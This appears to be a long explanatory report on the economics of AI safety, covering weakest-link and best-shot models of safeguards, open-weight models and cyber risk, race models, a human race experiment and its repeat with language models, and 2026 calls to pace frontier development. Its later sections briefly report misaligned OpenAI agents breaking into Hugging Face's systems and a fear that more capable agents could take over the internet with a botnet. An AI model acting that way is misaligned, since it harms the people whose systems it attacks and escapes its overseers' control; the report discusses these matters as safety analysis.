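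### When the leader gains by giving

Suppose the leader in the 10–2 split gives the laggard 2 units, making the split 8–4. The laggard then contributes 2 units instead of 1, and the leader matches this, so safety doubles from 1 to 2. The leader's private use falls from 9 units to 6, but its payoff rises from 9 (9 × 1) to 12 (6 × 2). The laggard's payoff rises from 1 to 4.

Two units is also the most the leader would want to give. A gift of *t* units raises safety by *t* ÷ 2, and it costs the leader *t* plus another *t* ÷ 2 to keep up. The leader's payoff is therefore

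*(9 − 1.5t) × (1 + t ÷ 2)*

which peaks at *t* = 2. A gift of 4 units would make the developers equal and raise safety to 3, but it would put the leader's payoff back at 9. The way contributions combine is decisive, because when safety was a sum, the same gift of 2 units would have lowered it from 5 to 4.

The leader could instead supply the laggard's safeguards directly, but this differs from a gift of compute only if the leader supplies more than 2 units. At 2 units, the laggard stops providing its own safeguards and puts both of its units into private use, so the outcome is the same as with a gift of compute. The leader does best by supplying 2.5 units, which raises safety to 2.5 and the payoffs to 12.5 for the leader and 5 for the laggard.

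The outcome would be much better if safeguards could be copied for free. The leader could then spend 5 units on protecting its own model and share the safeguards with the laggard. Safety would be 5 and the payoffs would be 25 and 10, the same as when published research was a pure public good.

### What a leader could actually share

Anthropic has published the framework it uses to decide which hacking requests its Fable 5 model should block, and has asked outsiders to help improve it. A rival can copy such a framework cheaply, as long as its own model stays closed. A richer company or a government institute could also share test results with a laggard that can't afford to study its model's hacking or biological abilities, although detailed results might guide attackers too. Help with security would mainly suit laggards with closed models, because a thief who steals a closed model's weights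 can do almost anything that a user of an open model can.

A laggard that releases its weights needs a different kind of help. If only a quarter of its spending on safeguards remains effective after release, safety in the 10–2 split starts at 0.25. Giving the laggard 2 units still doubles safety, but only to 0.5. Even in the 6–6 split, safety couldn't exceed 0.75 if one developer released its weights.

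Help given before a model's release is the most likely to remain effective afterward. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, test the model thoroughly, or decide not to publish it. Z.ai has done some of this without a gift from anyone. In August 2026 it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the delay achieved little.

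Politics and free riding both discourage larger transfers. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy American models' capabilities, and few companies want to help a competitor they suspect of copying them. Free riding arises because each rich American developer would benefit if another paid to protect the laggard's model. Government testing institutes avoid part of this problem because taxpayers fund them and they publish many of their findings.

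### When a laggard becomes the weak link

The weakest-link rule can't apply to every model. Thousands of small open models have no useful safeguards, and they do little harm because they can't help much with an attack. A better version of the rule sets safety by the least protected model among those capable enough to be dangerous.

In the 10–2 split, suppose only the leader's model is above that level. The laggard's safeguards don't matter yet, so the leader contributes 5 units and safety is 5. When the laggard's model crosses the level, safety drops from 5 to 1, even though neither developer has become richer or poorer. Four of the leader's 5 units no longer add to safety, so it takes them back, and its payoff falls from 25 to 9.

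The lag is the time the world has between those two moments. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders instead of the public. Z.ai published a model with comparable exploit-building ability around the end of August, so the defenders had between four and five months. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes from the same comparison that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That is a little strong given Lee and Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months, but a difference of a month or two would matter little to a hospital with old computers.

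Suppose a country needs 12 months to secure its hospitals once the leader reaches the dangerous level. The country would finish two-thirds of the work in time if the lag were 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, but less than half if it were 5.5 months, the middle of the July 2026 range.

Releasing an open-weight model that crosses the danger level also can't be undone. Even if Z.ai released a much safer successor, people could keep using GLM-5.3. Safety is set by the least protected dangerous model ever published, so later spending on safeguards can't raise it, and a transfer to fund them has to arrive before the release.

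Giving too early could bring the laggard to the dangerous level sooner. The laggard puts only half of a 2-unit gift into safety. The other half doubles its private use from 1 unit to 2, and private use includes training. Supplying safeguards directly doesn't avoid this, since it frees the same amount of the laggard's own compute.

### Would attackers choose the weakest safeguards?

An attacker might prefer a stronger closed model, even at the risk of a refusal or a ban. A rough way to compare the two is to multiply the damage each could enable by the chance of getting past its safeguards. Suppose a closed model could enable damage of 100 and an attacker gets through 5% of the time, while an open model could enable 60 and never refuses. The expected damage is 5 from the closed model and 60 from the open one. The closed model would be more dangerous only if the open one could enable less than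 5. The objection therefore holds when the open model is far less capable or the closed model's safeguards are poor.

GLM-5.3's lag behind the leading models looks small on some tasks and large on others. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). But it completed only 3 of 13 longer attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leaders. Attackers with simple aims may therefore find an open model good enough, while a government planning a long operation might still want the strongest one.

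There is little evidence from real attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security expert who thought that attackers' skill at using AI hadn't caught up with their ambitions. But around the beginning of October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using a hacking tool that ran on an open DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

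By the end of October, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws had led Lambert (2026) to reconsider earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert now thinks AI's cyber risks have started to materialise, but also sees the hurried patching of those flaws as a sign that the system is working.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

The leader can also use its model for defence, for example by finding software flaws. Once somebody finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, a second search for the same flaw adds nothing. That makes finding flaws roughly a best-shot good, and inequality helps to provide goods of this kind. In the 12-unit example, the richer developer would put half its endowment into defence and the other would put in nothing.

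| Endowments | Protection against misuse (smallest contribution) | Defence (largest contribution) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8–4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10–2 | 1 | 5 |

Each column treats one good on its own, so the numbers don't show whether better defence makes up for weaker safeguards.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, has found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Developers behind the frontier can find flaws too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 in 269 software projects. If Glasswing had missed many of those, the total benefit depends partly on the sum of developers' contributions, and the best-shot rule, which counts only the largest contribution, is only an approximation.

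Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Firefox's makers publish the code of some security fixes before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A best-shot discovery can therefore end in a weakest-link problem, with the slowest users at most risk. Firefox could shorten the delay by shipping updates faster, like building a dyke around one's own land in Brooks's example. A country can't protect itself from a new virus that quickly, so the leader's help with defence is probably worth more against hacking than against biological attacks.

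### Open models and outside research

Open weights also let people outside the leading companies study how models work and test new safeguards. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to the weights. Publishing weights may therefore add to safety research, which is a pure public good, while reducing protection against misuse, which depends on the least protected model.

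Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Baptista and Chen report a related argument from Z.ai, that small security teams and volunteer programmers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies for their tools. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

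These benefits are large for most open models, so a ban on all of them would be hard to justify. The case for publishing is weaker for models near the dangerous level, where a developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers and defenders. Much safety research doesn't need the most capable model. For example, someone working on safeguards that survive retraining needs weights to experiment on, but doesn't need a model that is good at building exploits.

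## How a lead affects safety: race models and a 2026 experiment

Race models assume that developers care a great deal about finishing first, whereas in the public-good models no developer cares how far ahead its rival gets. Race models show how much safety a developer will give up to win.

### Capability minus safety

The best-known race model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first, where

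*score = c − s*

Each unit of precaution therefore slows a team down by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. These probabilities depend only on the winner's precautions, because no other team's AI gets built.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team builds the safe AI, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

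Safety in this model is a public good in one respect, since either everyone escapes the disaster or nobody does. But its level is whatever the winning team chose, rather than the sum, minimum or maximum of all the teams' choices, and a team that chooses more safety is less likely to win.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard. Or the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays whenever *e* × *s* is more than Δ. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to the point where the laggard is no longer tempted:

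*leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1*

Suppose complete precautions would delay either team by ten months, so each month is worth 0.1. The leader is two months ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or four months of precautions, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard takes two months of precautions, so the teams would tie, and the leader wins ties in the model. If the leader took six months of precautions instead, the laggard could win with just under four. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win.

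The table keeps enmity at 0.5 and varies the lead.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 months | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 months | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 months or more | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

The laggard does better the further behind it is. A laggard two months behind would double its payoff by falling back another two months, because the leader would then have time to be careful.

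In a race, a gift that helps the laggard catch up makes everyone less safe. This is nearly the opposite of the weakest-link result, in which the leader gained by giving compute to the laggard. In practice, a gift of compute could have both effects, because the laggard could use part of it for safeguards and part for training.

The disaster figures are far too extreme to be forecasts. In the model, equally capable teams take no precautions, because even the smallest would lose them the race. The results also depend heavily on enmity. A company that would much rather see a rival succeed than a catastrophe might have an enmity of 0.1, and a lead of one month would then be enough for complete safety. A government racing a military rival might have an enmity close to 1 and need all ten months. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

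### Does it help to know a rival's capability?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

With two teams, a team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, chooses a safety level of *µ* ÷ 2*e*. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *c* ÷ (1 + *e*), so stronger teams are more careful. Both levels are capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the report's formulas.

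| Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. A careless winner is then possible only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety if their capabilities are close. As *µ* grows, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rarer still, so the race is safer when capabilities are private.

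The last row is an exception. With low enmity and a small *µ*, many teams are weak enough to take risks if they can't see their rivals, and publishing everyone's capability reduces the danger.

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model, but developers can't choose it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That argument is weaker now, because frontier developers constantly test their own models.

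### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They consider two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI, and let the weaker one win by luck. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

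*1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))*

The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. If the score gap is 0.2, the leading state wins 73% of the time at *m* = 5 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model reduces to the 2013 model. The race is less decisive when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when everyone can see the remaining steps.

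Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, under most parameter values, risk rises or stays the same as a race becomes more decisive. They prove this for states that don't know their rivals' capabilities. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the most decisive races are riskier than the least decisive ones. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply with *m*, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

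The reason is easiest to see with two equally capable teams that know they are equal. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε* ÷ 4, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has lost *ε* of safety for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

*s = 2 ÷ (m × e)*

At an enmity of 1, each team's safety is 0.4 if *m* is 5 and 0.2 if *m* is 10. In the 2013 model it would be zero. Luck makes equal teams more careful because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning.

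The case of unequal teams has to be solved numerically. The next table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, again counting one month as 0.1.

| Lead | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Higher score always wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 months | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 months | 47% | 58% | 50% |
| 10 months | 17% | 18% | 0% |

A longer lead reduces the risk in every column, but by less than the 2013 formula suggests, because a laggard can now win. With a ten-month lead and *m* at 5, the leader's safety is almost complete (0.98), while the laggard's is only 0.25. The laggard wins about a fifth of the time, and those cases account for most of the 17% risk of disaster. In the 2013 model, the laggard's recklessness forces the leader to hurry but never causes a disaster directly.

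The table also shows that a more decisive race is much more dangerous between equal teams, but the most decisive race is the safest when one team has a ten-month lead. This is why the finding about decisiveness includes the word "most".

### Rivals that are far apart and rivals that are close

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the 2013 result on information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is larger in a decisive race, so secrecy is safer. When the race depends more on luck, cutting safety gains little even against a close rival, so openness is safer.

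The switch comes at about *m* = 6 in their main simulation, which uses an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44. Above that point, secrecy's advantage may be small. For the same settings, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without secrecy.

They illustrate the two effects with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | Missile race of the 1950s (high risk) |
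| Capabilities public | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet achievement was real and visible. After the launch of Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil chose not to try to build a bomb. They had the technical ability but knew they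 were far behind.

The four cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they can't test it, and the missile race fits the model poorly because the United States wrongly believed it was behind. The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better because the same project changed over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the project to forecast a completion date. American spending then rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

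AI developers' capabilities are partly secret. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but a developer may use a stronger one internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a race model in which internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

The regular compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose would reveal more. If rivals could read them, SpaceXAI might learn that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose estimated compute was almost equal at the end of 2025, might learn that they are nearly tied. The effect could be small because compute is only a rough guide to capability, but it is a reason to give the detailed figures to an auditor and not to competitors.

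### When the loser's safety also counts

The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter suits a race with a single finishing line. It suits today's AI companies less well, since several frontier models are in use at the same time and any of them could cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average:

*overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety*

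The weight *γ* ranges from 1, where only the winner counts, to 0.5, where the winner and loser count equally. The paper points out that this is the weighted sum used in public-good models. It resembles Hirshleifer's rule for goods that fall between the sum and the minimum, except that the weights depend on who wins rather than who contributes least.

Risk rises as the loser's safety becomes more important. When teams don't know their own or their rival's capability and enmity is 1, each team's safety is proportional to *γ*, so lowering *γ* from 1 to 0.5 halves it (unless it was already at the maximum). A team's precautions still slow it down just as much, but now they cover only part of the danger. This adds the free-rider problem from the standard model to the pressure of the race. Losers also tend to be less capable and to take fewer precautions, so giving their choices more weight lowers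 the average level of safety.

The effect is weaker when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, moving *γ* from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety by a quarter instead of a half, because each team cares more about whether its rival's AI works safely.

### Could a longer lead make things worse?

A laggard with little hope of winning cautiously might take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that whether the laggard does so depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related result by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a larger gap always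 lowers the risk.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a model with a simpler choice. Two states can either pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Close rivals tend to race each other, much as in the 2013 model. If the states fear a loss of control enough, both pause. Between these cases, what they call "Subversion" can arise, in which a leader that is well ahead pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

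Subversion matters for any plan in which the leader uses its lead to slow down. The leader behaves better as its lead grows, but the danger may come from the laggard instead. How much that matters depends on whether the laggard can build something dangerous before the leader speeds up again.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk once the technology arrives, depending on the size of the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another of their results, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

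### A race between paid participants

In the 2013 model and its 2023 revision, teams choose their safety level once. Real developers can respond to each other many times, and an experiment can let people do the same. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

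In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 units per round, with more for unsafe moves.

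A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who played unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, had a 40% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

The table shows a player's average earnings if both players stick to one kind of move throughout.

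| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two plans does best by matching the rival, as in the two-player version of the dyke game. But players can also combine safe and unsafe moves, which undermines the outcome where both play safe. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries only about a 7% chance of a setback.

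### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither hypothesis held. From the second round on, the average share of unsafe moves was 56% at both risk levels.

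The researchers added the 10% condition later, after seeing that participants didn't behave as the original model predicted. The unsafe share in that condition was 64%, and the difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the groups differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between risk levels were not significant.

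The main findings come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. It uses the state of the race before each move to predict whether that move was unsafe. Only one of the two versions below also controls for the participant's first move.

| What went before | Coefficient, without first move | Coefficient, with first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
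| Opponent's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step the participant was ahead | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |

Among participants who had just played safe and were about level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Each step behind was associated with about 27% to 34% higher odds of playing unsafe, but this was only barely statistically significant, and only in the version of the analysis that controls for the first move.

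The position effect is weaker than the study's title suggests. Those coefficients apply only when both players had just played safe. When the participant had just played unsafe and the opponent had played safe, the second version gives a coefficient of about +0.17, so participants who were ahead played slightly less safely. Simpler versions that don't separate these situations also give positive coefficients (0.106 and 0.065), but neither is significant at the 5% level. One likely reason is that people who often play unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look reckless.

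The evidence for both findings is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, where the coefficient is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) for the opponent's last move and −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) for position. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves, but only suggestive evidence that falling behind made them less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either pattern as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

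The analysis also doesn't test the race models' main prediction, that both players become less careful when the gap between them is small. A single coefficient for "steps ahead" can only show whether the player in front behaves differently from the player behind. It could be zero even if both players were far less careful in close races than in lopsided ones.

### The same race played by language models

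In August 2026, a team that included both researchers repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe least often, at 17% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and humans 56%.

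The models also responded to different information than humans did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move and measured how much it relied on each input. For humans, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight and the gap in the race 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 4% and 44%.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead, as a player afraid of falling behind might. When its prompt described it as a risk-taker, it played unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was in the lead. This reversal may have the same cause as in the human data, since a model that plays unsafe more often is more likely to take the lead.

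Such descriptions had a much larger effect than position. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let AI agents make decisions in a real race might therefore have a lot of control over how cautious the agents were, though a laboratory game is weak evidence for that.

It is also unclear how well the AI players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. More capable models may do much better.

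### Private risk and shared risk

Neither experiment involved a shared good. A setback wiped out the winner's earnings and left the loser's untouched, so a safe move didn't protect the other player. That resembles a product failure whose losses the developer bears alone, whereas the disaster in the race models harms every team. The experiments test how players respond to their position and to their rivals' moves, but they can't show whether players contribute less to safety when someone else's precautions also protect them.

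Buckley and Croson's experiment, by contrast, had a shared good and unequal endowments for rich and poor contributors, but no race. A combined experiment could let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. It would need to give each player a substantial sum at the start, say 50 units, because a player who always plays safe against an unsafe rival earns only about 5 units in the present game and would otherwise have almost nothing to lose. It could also give some players a random head start, so that position no longer depended on how recklessly someone had already played. If both players made more unsafe moves after small head starts than after large ones, that would support the 2013 model. If only the players who started behind took more risks, fear of falling behind would be the better explanation.

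## The 2026 call to pace frontier development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on every frontier developer, including his own company, to slow down. He addressed the whole industry because a developer that slows down alone risks losing the lead to a less careful rival.

### The September call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

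Pacing, in the essay's sense, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't require companies to halt training. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

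Anthropic committed on its own to one part of the plan, embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with access much like an employee's, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The rest of the plan would require companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the call within hours. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing. But President Trump repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

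### The November plan

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law to regulate frontier models, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that the law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory and moderate the rate of progress across the industry.

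The most specific proposal is a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself and may lengthen it.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

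### A model of two firms and a safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh responded to the September essay within two weeks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they ask under what conditions firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is everything it has developed so far. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

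There is danger only when the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the distance between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

Until a disaster happens, each firm earns

*profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)*

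The parameter *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. The firms in the model ignore harm to the public, so it probably understates how willing real companies are to slow down. But competition may make *α* large. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI spending will exceed $7 trillion over five years, which developers will have to recoup by outpacing competitors.

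### When pacing can last

A firm that keeps its capability exactly at the safety threshold develops at speed *g* instead of 1, so it gives up 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. If it does this alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms do it, they avoid the hazard, and each also suffers less damage from its rival's progress, so its profit growth falls by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

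These two costs are the cutoffs in the model's main result. Firms compare them with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing from the threshold by as much as the actual hazard does. The last column uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
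| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Below the lower cutoff, an agreement to pace wouldn't last, because either firm could do better by racing, whatever the other did. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. A public call like Amodei's is most useful in this middle range, where it could persuade each company that the others would slow down too.

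Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because keeping pace with the threshold then requires giving up less growth. At *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers later in the race.

Nobody has measured where AI developers fall, but a rough calculation isn't encouraging. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. A chance of exactly 10% would be a hazard of about 1% a year. At that hazard, firms that care only about profit would race if pacing together reduced their annual profit growth by more than about one percentage point. The reduction would probably be much larger for companies whose revenue can grow by nearly half in three months. The relevant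 hazard is higher than 1%, though, because a disaster could end a company's profits without killing everyone. Still, the comparison suggests that voluntary pacing needs either motives other than profit or a law with penalties.

### Slowing down alone

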